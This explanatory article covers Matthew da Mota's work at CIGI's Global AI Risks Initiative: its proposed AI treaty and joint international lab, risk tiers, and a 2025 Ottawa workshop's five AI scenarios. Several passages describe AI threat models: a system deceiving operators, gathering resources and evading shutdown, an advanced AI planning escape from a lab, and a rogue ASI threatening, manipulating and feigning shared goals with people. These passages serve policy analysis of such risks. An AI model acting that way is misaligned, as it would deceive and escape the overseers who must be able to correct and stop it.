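# Matthew da Mota's role in CIGI's Global AI Risks Initiative

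## The initiative and da Mota's job in it

The Global AI Risks Initiative is a program of the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. Its staff work on how governments could agree on rules for AI systems whose dangers would cross borders. Matthew da Mota was its senior research associate and program manager until October 2025. In that job he co-wrote some of the initiative's publications. The initiative's main proposal, an international treaty on AI, dates from before he became program manager.

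CIGI calls itself independent and non-partisan. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper by Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues that CIGI published in December 2024, lists CIGI's supporters as the Government of Canada, the Government of Ontario and CIGI's founder, Jim Balsillie. Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic grant maker with a program on risks from advanced AI, recommended $300,000 for the initiative in July 2024, according to the copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Centre for International Governance Innovation — Global AI Risks Initiative*.

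### What the initiative is for

CIGI printed the same statement of purpose in the initiative's 2024 and 2026 publications. The initiative exists to advance the international governance that global AI risks will require. Its staff try to win over policy makers, AI researchers, governance experts and civil society, and to supply them with workable policies.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), the paper that proposed the treaty, gives the fullest account of the reasoning. A government can regulate the AI companies on its own soil, but those rules protect nobody if someone abroad uses a foreign company's model to design a pathogen. Governments may therefore be unable to keep their own citizens safe without each other's help. The paper also gives two arguments for cooperation that don't depend on catastrophe. The first is that markets alone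 will probably not carry the benefits of AI to poorer countries, where many people are still offline (37 percent of people in Africa used the internet, against up to 91 percent in Europe). The second is about legitimacy, because a few people in a handful of companies now decide whether to build systems that surpass humans, without anyone else having a say.

Duncan Cass-Beggs, the lead author with Stephen Clare, is the initiative's executive director. From 2016 to 2022 he led the Strategic Foresight Unit at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, according to the OECD's profile *Duncan Cass-Beggs*. Strategic foresight means preparing for several possible futures instead of only the most likely one. He brought the method to CIGI, and he and da Mota later applied it to national security. He was still running the initiative in February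 2026, when The Tribune's *India has crucial role in pulling world together on AI* (2026) reported his remarks from an AI summit in New Delhi.

### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. In their February 2026 report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota picture it as a virtual worker who can do any computer-based job as well as an expert. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) vastly exceeds people at most or all of those tasks. Cass-Beggs and da Mota admit that "vastly" is vague, and suggest imagining a gap like the one between an insect and an adult human. They expect AGI to be a short stage, because its developer can run many copies of it day and night, including to improve AI.

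Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues called it weaponization and gave as examples engineered pathogens and cyberweapons that could disrupt critical infrastructure around the world. They also worried that AI might put such weapons within reach of terrorist groups, criminals and careless people.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, or that they gradually lose their say as they automate more decisions. In the sudden version, a system deceives its operators, gathers resources and evades attempts to shut it down. In the gradual version, companies and governments hand over decisions because their competitors are doing so, and people eventually stop mattering much to the economy or to politics, even though each system does roughly what its user wants. In 2024, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues mentioned the gradual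 version only in a footnote. By 2026, Cass-Beggs and da Mota had included it in the main text and listed it among the major security risks.

### Da Mota's path through CIGI

Da Mota came to AI policy from literature. His doctoral thesis in comparative literature, *Once upon a time in the Oeste*, was on epic, narrative and history in the early modern Iberian world. The University of Toronto's *Alumni Thesis Topics (2005–present)* dates it March 13, 2023. His Queen's University profile, *Matthew da Mota*, describes the research as a study of historical narrative, written evidence and political power.

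Da Mota carried some of this over into his work on AI. *Libraries and Research Institutions Will Need Strong AI Governance*, a CIGI article he signed with his title at the initiative, starts from the American philosopher Hayden White's idea that historians make sense of scattered facts by arranging them into a story. Da Mota thought librarians do something similar. The way they order a collection suggests certain routes through it, and AI search tools will suggest routes too. He worried about who would own those tools. Elsevier and Clarivate already license much of the academic literature to universities for high fees, and are among the few companies building AI to search it. He wanted researchers and librarians to agree on what research is for before the tools arrived. Since research institutions are too scattered to write a common policy, he suggested a technical standard as one way to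 reach that agreement.

Da Mota then chaired the team that drafted Canada's 2025 national standard on AI in research institutions, as Lexpert's *First-of-its-kind standard on AI and machine learning in research* reported. When the draft went out for comment, the Digital Governance Council's *Public Review Open* quoted him under his full title at the initiative. A small university library can use the standard to decide how to adopt AI safely, whereas the initiative was set up for less ordinary problems, such as rogue superintelligence.

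The order of da Mota's posts is not obvious from the sources. CIGI's publications list him as the initiative's program manager in December 2024, and the scenarios report describes him as a former program manager who served "until October 2025". Queen's University does not mention the initiative. According to its account, he first worked on international AI governance and security at CIGI's Digital Policy Hub, then held a postdoctoral fellowship on how AI is changing research, shared between the Hub and the University of Toronto's Media Ethics Lab.

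Queen's University probably lists the two posts in the wrong order. The work it lists first closely matches CIGI's description of what he did at the initiative, which would put the fellowship afterwards. That would leave only October 2025 to February 2026 for the fellowship, and by February he was already a senior policy researcher at the Canadian SHIELD Institute, another think tank. There is more room for it in the 21 months between his thesis and December 2024. The most likely order is therefore the doctorate, the fellowship, the initiative and then SHIELD, but this is an inference because Queen's University gives no dates for either post.

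Da Mota probably took over as program manager in the second half of 2024. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues list Dawn Dimowo in that job in the treaty paper, where they cite a press release from June 2024 and write about a United Nations summit that September as still to come. They list Clare and Zaheed Kara as senior research associates. Da Mota was a senior research associate and program manager at the same time, which suggests his job was part research and part administration.

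At SHIELD he continued to work on security and technology, with more emphasis on Canadian sovereignty. He was a research director there by June 2026, when The Wire Report interviewed him about the poor sovereignty rating the institute had given the federal government's AI strategy (*Q&A*, 2026).

While at the initiative, da Mota sat with Cass-Beggs on a panel about trust in AI on February 11, 2025, an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The host was the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a University of Toronto centre for the study of technology and society. The programme, ENS-PSL's *Building Trust in AI*, listed CIGI to speak on coalitions for international standards, with a focus on major risks. According to the University of Toronto's *Building Trust in AI*, Cass-Beggs spoke about trust's role in building global frameworks. Da Mota also took part as a co-author of the paper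 under discussion, which Beth Coleman of the host institute had led. He distinguished the trustworthiness of a machine from the trust between people and the institutions that deploy it. Coleman concluded that reliability helps, but public trust in an AI system depends more on what people think of those who run it.

### Who wrote what

Da Mota co-wrote four of the initiative's publications. He wrote the scenarios report with Cass-Beggs; it grew out of a workshop for security officials in Ottawa and appeared four months after he left. He also co-wrote a paper on an international AI lab where several states would jointly develop AI that is too risky for single companies or countries. The other two are articles in the online publication Tech Policy Press. He is listed first on one of them, *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch*, which he wrote with Cass-Beggs.

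Others at the initiative wrote some of its publications without da Mota. Cass-Beggs, Clare, Dimowo and Kara wrote the treaty paper. Cass-Beggs was the sole author of *A Welcome Voice for Canada on the Future of AI*, which urged Canada to set up new AI institutions before its G7 presidency in 2025.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota thank their colleagues Christo Hall, Emily Osborne and Bruna dos Santos for research and analysis on the scenarios report. Hall was a researcher for the initiative and also worked at McMaster University's Digital Society Lab. According to Tech Policy Press's profile *Christo Hall*, he worked on AI standards, public consultations and international governance.

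Da Mota helped get the Global South paper of December 2024 published but did not write it. CIGI credits him as program manager, and the authors thank him, among others, for feedback and assistance. Cass-Beggs was the only one of the five authors from CIGI. Three of the others, including both lead authors, Cecil Abungu and Marie Victoire Iradukunda, had worked at the ILINA Program, a research group that Abungu coordinates.

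### The argument of the Global South paper

Abungu and colleagues wrote about "highly capable AI", meaning systems that can do economically valuable work at or above the human level. They expected wealthy countries and China to build such systems in five to ten years. They argued that the damage would be worst in countries that already have weak institutions, export economies that depend on cheap labour, or recurring wars.

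Many poorer countries compete by offering cheap labour. Once AI can handle telemarketing or IT support, companies that sent this work abroad can bring it home and automate it, and better robots could let them do the same with manufacturing. The profits would go mostly to the countries that own the technology.

The authors feared that autonomous weapons would make war politically easier, because fewer soldiers die, and would let small groups mount large attacks. They argued that armed groups in poor countries could get such weapons without the expertise and computing power to build them. Foreign governments have been accused of supplying drones to the factions in Sudan, groups can also buy from smugglers and commercial sellers, and prices fall over time. The argument is convincing for drones, but it is less clear that a state would hand over its most capable AI as readily.

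They saw a similar danger in domestic repression. AI agents could watch dissidents indefinitely at little cost, and AI-run security forces might be less likely than human ones to refuse an order. The usual defences are courts, privacy laws and civil society groups, which are weak in many of these countries.

The evidence on manipulation is weaker. Abungu and colleagues argued that people in the Global South are easier to manipulate because they trust AI more and have had less schooling. Their evidence on trust came partly from a survey that found high trust in AI in Brazil, China, India and South Africa, although they had excluded China from their definition of the Global South. They extrapolated the effect of schooling from studies of who believes misinformation, which is a related but different question.

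They also expected AI to spread Western norms, because developers train models largely on internet text that over-represents the West and then correct them with human feedback that has its own biases. They thought fine-tuning a model on local data would not fix this, because it doesn't change the model's basic standards for right and wrong answers.

The last danger is mass death, possibly human extinction, from AI that pursues goals its developers never intended. Local weakness plays no real part in this danger, since such a catastrophe would reach rich countries too. The authors added that this would be unjust, because people who had gained little from the technology would die from it.

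Abungu and colleagues doubted that domestic rules could do much about this. Users can get around a national block with a virtual private network, the data centres may be in another country, and regulators are short of money and expertise. They knew of no regulator in the Global South that had yet investigated the use of AI in its own society. They urged governments to act while companies were still developing the technology. They recommended appointing expert groups specifically on highly capable AI, writing its risks into national and regional policy, and forming coalitions to press AI companies and Western governments. They did not explain what leverage such a coalition would have, and they did not recommend the treaty that their co-author Cass-Beggs had proposed earlier that year.

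## The proposed treaty and joint international laboratory

The initiative's main proposal is a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges, a treaty in which states would agree on aims first and negotiate specific duties later. Its most ambitious part is a joint international AI lab, the only place where anyone could legally build the riskiest permitted systems. Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed both in 2024, and da Mota later co-wrote a paper on the lab.

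### Why the initiative wants a treaty

National rules can't stop harm that comes from abroad. A treaty could if states kept to it, but they have reasons to cheat. Suppose the United States and China both think a certain kind of AI is too dangerous to build. Both are safer if neither builds it, but if each suspects the other of building it in secret, each will start to fear falling behind, and they may end up in a race that neither wanted. Cass-Beggs and colleagues concluded that states would need agreements they could verify and enforce.

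The temptation is stronger for a government that thinks it can control the system, because building it first may then look like a decisive advantage. A government that expects the system to escape its operators gains nothing by building it first. The authors wrote that cooperation would require a strong shared understanding of the risks. Without it, the government most confident in its control would have the most reason to cheat.

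They named three global challenges: sharing the benefits of AI, reducing its most serious risks, and making legitimate decisions about its future. The benefits include vaccines, green technology and other goods that no company or country has enough reason to fund alone. They thought governments should decide how to share the gains before anyone has them. They cited the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies promise to give away profits above a very high level, such as 1 percent of world output.

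The initiative doesn't want a few AI companies alone to make decisions such as whether to build systems far beyond human ability, when to hand oversight of critical systems to AI, and what rights an AI should have if it gains moral standing.

### How the treaty would work

Under a framework convention, countries first agree on aims, principles and a way of making further decisions. They then negotiate protocols, which are agreements on particular problems, and can sign these one by one. Governments have used this form for climate change and cross-border organized crime.

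The AI convention would commit its members to AI that is beneficial, safe and inclusive. A Conference of the Parties, where all member states meet, would guide the work. Cass-Beggs and colleagues sketched nine possible protocols on subjects including access to AI tools, military use, highly persuasive AI and the possible arrival of sentient machines. They suggested leaving most new institutions to the protocols so that disputes over those institutions wouldn't delay the convention.

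The climate precedent is only partly encouraging. Countries adopted the climate convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission targets, in 1997. But Kyoto took effect only in 2005, the United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. An AI treaty on that timetable would come too late for dangers that the authors thought possible within a few years. They accepted that negotiators would have to move much faster than usual.

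This urgency is one reason they wanted a protocol on public safety early. Weaponized or uncontrolled AI could kill millions or even billions of people. They also expected rival states to agree more easily on avoiding mass death than on sharing wealth. Negotiators could still work on the other protocols at the same time.

A state that signed the safety protocol would have to stop anyone under its effective control from developing or using AI that posed unacceptable risks. It would also have to enforce common standards and cooperate with monitoring of its AI facilities. A core group of countries could start the protocol, but the goal was for every country to join eventually, because a single country outside it could endanger the rest.

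### The four tiers

The protocol would sort AI systems by the risk they pose to the whole world.

| Tier | Global risk | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negligible | Each country regulates as it likes |
| 2 | Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets global standards |
| 3 | Tolerable | Only the joint international AI lab may build and run the system |
| 4 | Unacceptable | Nobody may build the system until better safeguards lower the risk |

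The labels are a little confusing, since a "tolerable" risk is higher than a "manageable" one. To get a tier-two licence, a developer might have to pass outside safety tests and show that it can stop determined hackers from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. Tier three exists because competing companies and countries may cut corners on safety.

Scientists would estimate how risky a system is, and governments would set the thresholds between tiers. Cass-Beggs and colleagues compared this with nuclear power, where regulators typically require each reactor's chance of severe core damage to stay below 1 in 10,000 per year. If 400 reactors were exactly at that limit, the world could expect one such accident about every 25 years.

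The same yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 would be far more alarming for an AI system that could kill everyone. It adds up to about 1 percent over a century and, in a world of eight billion people, amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year. The paper defined risk as likelihood multiplied by severity, so the worse an outcome is, the lower its acceptable probability. It did not propose a figure for AI.

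### One system and five bodies

Suppose a company wants to train a model that can do AI research by itself, and member states have decided that licensed systems may carry at most a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of global catastrophe. The company would apply to its national licensing body, which works to standards set by the treaty's agency.

The commission, the treaty's scientific body, estimates the risk. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the scientists rely partly on stand-ins such as the computing power needed to train it. Their estimates range from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. Cass-Beggs and colleagues wanted regulators to use the most cautious estimates when the science is unsettled, so the company doesn't get its licence.

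The case then goes to the council, the political body that sets the tiers. On the agency's recommendation, the council can authorize the laboratory to build the model if the benefits to the world justify the risk. If the council finds the risk unacceptable even in the laboratory, the model falls into tier four and nobody may train it. A breakthrough in safety research could later move it down to tier two.

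Suppose another member state lets a company train the same model in secret. The agency notices and recommends a response. The accused state denies the allegation, so the adjudicator, which works like a court, hears the dispute and recommends a penalty. The council decides whether to impose it.

All of this depends on the agency detecting dangerous AI development. The authors admitted that governments might have to track the use of computing power around the world and cut off some users, and that much of the technology for this was far from ready. They also expected that cheaper computing or better algorithms could let more people build dangerous systems, which would make computing power a less reliable measure of danger and give inspectors many more places to monitor.

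The risk estimates are just as shaky. The authors described the methods as in their infancy, but thought the cautious rule would push developers to improve them, since better evidence could earn a licence. That is plausible where tests can establish the level of risk, but the authors also asked whether anyone can get such assurance for a technology without precedent. If not, experts could keep disagreeing by a factor of a thousand, as they do in this example, and the tier would depend largely on which experts were chosen.

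Cass-Beggs and colleagues also left open how the council would vote. Vetoes would let either the United States or China protect its own companies, but both countries would be much less likely to join without them.

### The joint laboratory

The treaty paper describes the laboratory only briefly. The laboratory would run the only computing facility permitted to train systems above the limit for licensed development, and would do safety research for the whole world. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy 2025) examines the idea in more detail, including the laboratory's goals, functions and governance, and compares it with a national "AGI Manhattan Project", named after the American program that built the first atomic bombs.

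That alternative had backing in Washington, where the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in 2024 that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The security argument for government involvement is reasonable. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by RAND, an American research organization, that companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights without government help.

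The main objection to a national project is that it invites other countries to start their own. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, called such a race a "suicide race" in his response to the commission's report, *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024). A joint lab would give the leading powers less reason to race, provided they trusted each other not to do secret work at home. It could also call on government security services to protect its models, although some of the states best able to steal them would already be members.

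Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy drew on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories for the lab's procedures and decision making. Scientists in those laboratories handle the deadliest pathogens, such as Ebola, in sealed rooms and protective suits, under strict rules about who may enter and what they may do. They are a sensible model for tier three because governments allow some very dangerous research for its benefits but confine it to a few specialized places.

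The comparison is weaker on containment. A virus has to leave the building physically, but a thief can copy a model's weights over a network. The initiative also fears that an advanced AI might plan its own escape, which a virus doesn't do.

Security was therefore an important part of the design. The three authors considered how the lab should protect its proprietary research, prevent unauthorized access and leaks, and identify and respond to threats to global security from advanced AI. They acknowledged that the proposal has limits and needs more research. One obvious difficulty is that members would have to share enough to build trust while worrying about what information the others' scientists might take home.

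### Who would control the lab

A lab with the world's most powerful AI would be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to rule the world. Cass-Beggs and da Mota addressed this risk in a footnote to their 2026 scenarios report. They argued that even citizens of an established democracy may be safer if rival military powers control ASI together than if their own government controls it alone.

They reason that constitutional checks may fail against a faction that controls both the army and an ASI, because the faction could crush any opposition at home. Rival powers have their own armies, so if one member tried to seize the shared ASI, the others could threaten to retaliate.

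This argument has a gap, because in the same report Cass-Beggs and da Mota assume that whoever controls an ASI has "effective omnipotence" over anyone who doesn't. Once a member had seized the system, the others' weapons might be useless. Retaliation can only deter a takeover that the other members would see in time to stop. The lab would probably need physical safeguards too, such as hardware divided among several countries or a system that runs only with several members' consent. They concede that a small international faction might capture the joint body, and say that its designers would have to guard against this.

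### Whether the United States and China would join

The two countries with the most advanced AI companies would give up the most under the treaty. As evidence that they might cooperate, Cass-Beggs and colleagues pointed to a shared interest in keeping autonomous weapons under human oversight and out of nuclear systems. They also noted that both countries had signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which called for international work on AI risks. The declaration is weak evidence, because signing it required little of either country and neither had to give up a lead in AI.

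Goldstein and Salib (2025) are more hopeful about a direct deal between the United States and China. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, they argued that both countries would do best by jointly backing the world's leading AI lab. Two governments can reach a deal more easily than nearly two hundred can. But they would then be deciding for everyone else, and the initiative makes much the same complaint about AI companies.

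By 2026, Cass-Beggs and da Mota still thought that preventing rogue ASI would probably take a binding agreement, at least between the leading AI powers. But they had also come to argue that if those powers refused for now, other governments should prepare agreements for them to join later.

According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that compares AI with nuclear technology, AI governance may develop as a patchwork of overlapping institutions. That would be messier than a single treaty with five bodies, but the proposed treaty leaves some room for it by allowing existing institutions to be adapted to do the bodies' work. The review also covers the objection that governments were united in their response to the atomic bombing of Hiroshima but are not united on AI.

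### Rival designs

Some researchers want a treaty that postpones superintelligence, potentially for decades, with inspections to enforce it. This would in effect put all such systems in tier four, with no joint lab to build them in the meantime. It would avoid creating a prize for factions to fight over, but inspectors would still have to find secret projects, possibly for much longer.

The initiative has moved partly towards this position. In their 2026 report, Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommended that no one develop AGI or ASI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. They still wanted governments to prepare for joint control in case that happens.

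In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) covered an intermediate plan in which the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown" and several companies in several countries would develop more powerful AI gradually, perhaps over a decade. This would concentrate power less than a single lab would, but the companies would still be competitors, so the plan would depend heavily on verification to stop them from speeding up.

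Other proposals differ mainly in who takes part. Researchers at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, have considered an international AGI project overseen by a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. Such a coalition would be easier to assemble than one that included China, but China would have strong reason to keep racing. The shared-control argument would also be weaker, because allies are less likely to threaten each other with force.

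*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that mid-sized economies pool their computing power and talent to build frontier models. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in these countries. The plan could give smaller countries more influence, but it would also add a competitor at the frontier, and the initiative wants fewer competitors there.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's open global investment model would leave development to companies and let people and governments around the world buy shares in them. It would need less diplomacy than a joint lab and would spread the profits. But shareholders depend on courts to protect their rights, and a company that controlled an ASI might be able to ignore the courts.

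Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite a deterrence proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that doesn't require a treaty. Under it, states would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate AI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest considering this approach while cooperation is weak, and agreeing in advance on predictable forms of sabotage and retaliation so that a clash doesn't escalate by accident.

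### The agreements of late 2026

Calls for international action became more prominent in September 2026, after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments around a proposed slowdown. Experts assessed these commitments in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, the lawyers Koh and Walton (2026) called for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed world leaders' calls at the United Nations for pacing and coordination, but wanted practical solutions. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) took a warning from Anthropic seriously, but cautioned against using it to entrench American labs or escalate the rivalry with Beijing.

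The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which followed on September 29, is much weaker than the initiative's treaty. It is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

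The outside audits somewhat resemble the checks that a tier-two licence might require. But all six companies are American, and they made their promises to one government. The accord gives other countries no say over how much risk their citizens bear, and it places no duties on Chinese developers. A voluntary accord also can't ban a system worldwide or give a joint lab the sole right to build it.

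Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on governance may become politically possible only in a crisis. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also expected that a shock could suddenly make drastic policies acceptable, as the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 did. One reason Cass-Beggs and colleagues had given for designing the treaty early was that governments caught without a plan might rush into a bad one. Having a plan ready would help after a serious but limited accident, but it would do little good after a rogue ASI emerged, since Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it would most likely be too late to stop it by then.

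## The 2025 national security workshop and its five scenarios

On March 26, 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa to discuss how advanced AI could affect national security by 2030. The initiative hosted the one-day workshop with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Staff from Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight organization, led two of the discussion groups.

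The group met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, who else took part or where any of them work. People can speak more freely this way, but readers of the workshop report can't tell whether an alarming remark came from an intelligence officer or from someone whose company sells AI.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota published the report in 2026, after da Mota had left CIGI. They adapted the main text from a background paper that participants received before the workshop, and summarized the discussion in an appendix. The scenarios are therefore Cass-Beggs and da Mota's own, and the participants reacted to them. Participants could comment on a draft but did not have to endorse the final version.

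### How the authors chose the scenarios

The authors started from three uncertainties: how capable AI will be by 2030, whether people will be able to control it, and how many developers will be at the frontier. They sketched five paths for capability:

- Stall: AI is barely better than today.
- Plateau: AI improves, then slows down short of AGI.
- Fast: AI keeps improving steadily and is heading for AGI.
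- Accelerating: AI helps to improve AI and reaches AGI.
- Exponential: many AGI systems work in parallel and produce ASI.

They considered only two extremes of control, high and low. The frontier could have many developers (say, ten or more companies with similar systems), two (perhaps one project each in the United States and China) or one with an unbeatable lead. With the five paths, these options make 30 combinations.

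From these they chose five, favouring extreme cases over the most likely ones because extreme cases are harder to handle and governments usually neglect them. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) presents four other AI scenarios, likewise as a way to question assumptions and not as predictions.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota treated plateau and fast progress as nearly the same, since nobody living through a plateau could be sure it would last unless governments enforced it. They left out AGI because they expected it to lead to ASI almost immediately. For AI below AGI, they kept only the controllable versions, because weaker systems are easier to control and because people adopt reliable systems more widely, which creates more opportunities for misuse and more dependence. They thought humans were highly unlikely to be able to control ASI, but they included controllable ASI because some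 companies and policy makers are counting on it.

These rules are reasonable for a one-day exercise, but they leave gaps. No scenario covers AI that falls short of AGI but is mostly beyond human control, or a long AGI stage in which AI does much of the research on its successors but people can still intervene. ASI arrives by 2030 in three of the five scenarios, which a casual reader could easily take as a prediction.

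### The five scenarios

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main risk | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than in 2026, but more reliable | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, below AGI, mostly controllable | Economic upheaval and gradual loss of control | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable ASIs | War between the powers that control them | Cooperate internationally to prevent conflict |
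| Hyperpower | One controllable ASI | Global tyranny | Cooperate internationally so that ASI serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable ASIs | Human extinction or disempowerment | Cooperate internationally so that nobody builds one |

The authors called the AI Stall scenario highly unrealistic but included it to show how much would change through adoption alone. In it, competitors catch up with the leading companies, prices fall, and anyone with a phone can afford AI. Productivity rises, and governments use some of the extra revenue to retrain workers. But attackers benefit more than defenders, who are slow to protect themselves against AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

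In Precarious Precipice, AI agents finish tasks that take experts hours or days, especially in fields such as coding, where results are easy to check. Bottlenecks still keep AI below AGI, and experts disagree about whether progress will soon slow down or accelerate sharply. Countries fall behind economically and militarily if they adopt too little AI, but if they adopt too much, they risk failures in critical systems and their people may gradually lose influence. A country that holds back alone will fall behind the others, so the authors suggested that countries agree on common limits. They also described a version in which governments create the plateau by banning AGI and ASI, which they expected to be hard to maintain but prosperous and much less precarious.

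Hypercompetition has two versions. In one, two American companies, two Chinese companies and one from elsewhere each have an ASI, controlled by the chief executive and a few colleagues. These companies are powerful enough to direct governments. In the other, the United States and China have each nationalized their AI companies and built one ASI. Neither country can be sure of winning a war, so they may settle into a stable standoff. The danger is greatest before then, when either side could misjudge the other's strength.

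The authors recommended bringing AI companies under democratic state control before they build ASI. That would make the corporate version less likely, but it could help bring about the version that begins with nationalization.

In the Hyperpower scenario, one company or government pulls ahead by using its AI to build better AI, then sabotages its competitors. A small faction that captured the system could impose its values on future generations. The proposed safeguards included stronger checks inside companies and governments, and shared international control, which is also the argument for the joint lab.

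The flyingpenguin blog post *The AI Crisis Is the Governance* (2026) objects that this concentration of power has already happened, citing Pentagon contracts worth $200 million each for Anthropic, Google and xAI. The contracts are a reason to worry about how much governments depend on a few companies. But three competing suppliers are very different from a single actor that nobody can resist.

The Rogue ASI scenario begins with a race in which reckless developers beat careful ones. In the scenario, controlling AI is at first like children keeping adults locked in a room, and later like ants trying to stop a corporation from building a power plant. The ASI initially needs people, so it pays, threatens or persuades them to work for it, and pretends to share their goals. Once it has robot factories that can build more robot factories, it no longer needs people.

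The authors also suggested emergency measures, such as destroying the data centre where a rogue system is running or shutting down the internet. They considered prevention far safer because the system might hide, or talk people out of acting, until it was too late.

### Policies to start now

Cass-Beggs and da Mota sorted their recommendations into two groups. One group, the "no regrets" policies, would help in most or all scenarios. These policies include protecting networks from cyberattacks, monitoring AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers and storing knowledge where it would survive an internet shutdown. American policy makers discussed "no-regrets" actions on AGI at a forum in the US Capitol in September 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026).

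Each "necessary bet" matters mainly in one scenario. A new system for distributing income would be a necessary bet for Precarious Precipice, where job losses could be extreme. For Rogue ASI, the bet would be giving governments the ability they would need to stop anyone in the world from building ASI until there is enough evidence that people can control it.

The authors wanted governments to implement both the "no regrets" policies and the bets as soon as possible, because AI could advance suddenly and leave no time to start. A cautious government would carry out the "no regrets" policies but only prepare the bets. The argument for acting early is persuasive for international monitoring, which would be useless if it began after the breakthrough it was supposed to detect.

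The argument is less persuasive for the whole list, because some of the recommendations conflict. For AI Stall, the authors recommended removing regulations that slow adoption. For Precarious Precipice, they recommended international limits, if needed, on how much of society to automate. A government can draft both policies but can't fully carry them out at the same time. The authors described the costs of acting now as "relatively modest" compared with the stakes, but didn't estimate the cost of any policy.

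### The 5 percent argument

Many officials doubt that AGI will arrive soon. The authors answered that even a 5 percent chance of AGI or ASI within five years would make it irresponsible for governments to have no plans, because the consequences could be large.

Some made-up numbers show why this is reasonable. Suppose AGI or ASI has a 5 percent chance of arriving within five years and, if it arrives, a 10 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.5 percent over the five years, or about 1 in 1,000 per year. That is ten times the usual limit on the yearly chance of severe core damage at a nuclear reactor, and the damage would be far worse. A government that plans for reactor accidents can't consistently dismiss this risk because it is unlikely.

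The 5 percent was only an example. Cass-Beggs takes shorter timelines seriously. According to the notice for his talk *International Coalition on Superintelligence Risks*, most informed estimates put AI that could threaten human extinction 2 to 10 years away.

But the argument isn't enough for a government to decide how much to spend or what to spend it on. That depends on how far each policy would reduce the risk and how much would be lost by adopting it if AGI never came. An emergency plan for isolating a data centre is cheap, and little is lost if nobody uses it. A worldwide ban on more powerful AI would mean a much greater loss, since people would also give up the benefits of systems that might have turned out safe.

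A government that feared a rival's Hyperpower more than a rogue ASI could use the same 5 percent to justify racing ahead with its own crash program. The case for cooperating, and not just preparing, also depends on the claim that ASI would probably escape human control or the argument that no single faction should be trusted with it. Most disagreement is likely to be about those claims rather than the 5 percent.

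### What the participants said

The report's executive summary presents the need to prepare for AGI or ASI within five years as the workshop's main finding. In the 2026 forum *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider*, Balkan Devlen, a foresight researcher at the Montreal Institute for Global Security, wrote that the exercise had "concluded" this. According to the appendix, participants did want preparation to start immediately. But the organizers had given them scenarios in which ASI existed by 2030 and asked them to imagine living there, so their answers are not independent evidence that ASI could come that soon.

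According to the executive summary, participants also recommended that nobody build AGI or ASI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. The appendix records support for agreements to prevent a rogue ASI, but it contains no such rule for AGI.

Participants also raised more ordinary dangers. The AI Stall group thought AI adoption alone would transform national security, and worried that security services would be too slow to notice. The Precarious Precipice group feared that people would forget how to do work by hand once machines had taken it over. Da Mota raised a similar concern about the armed forces in his contribution to the 2026 forum, warning that AI meant to support human judgment could weaken it. He did not discuss AGI or ASI there.

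In the Hyperpower scenario, one group imagined that an American company controlled the only ASI, and another imagined that China did. The first group debated whether ASI could solve the world's problems or whether political will would still be lacking. It saw nuclear war as the main risk because a rival might strike before the gap grew too wide, and it thought the mere belief that someone had ASI could start a conflict. The second group identified no benefits, and some of its members called Chinese control the worst thing that could happen. They trusted the United States as an ally. When someone asked what would happen if that changed, some suggested hoping to be on its good side. The authors are more wary, even of established democracies.

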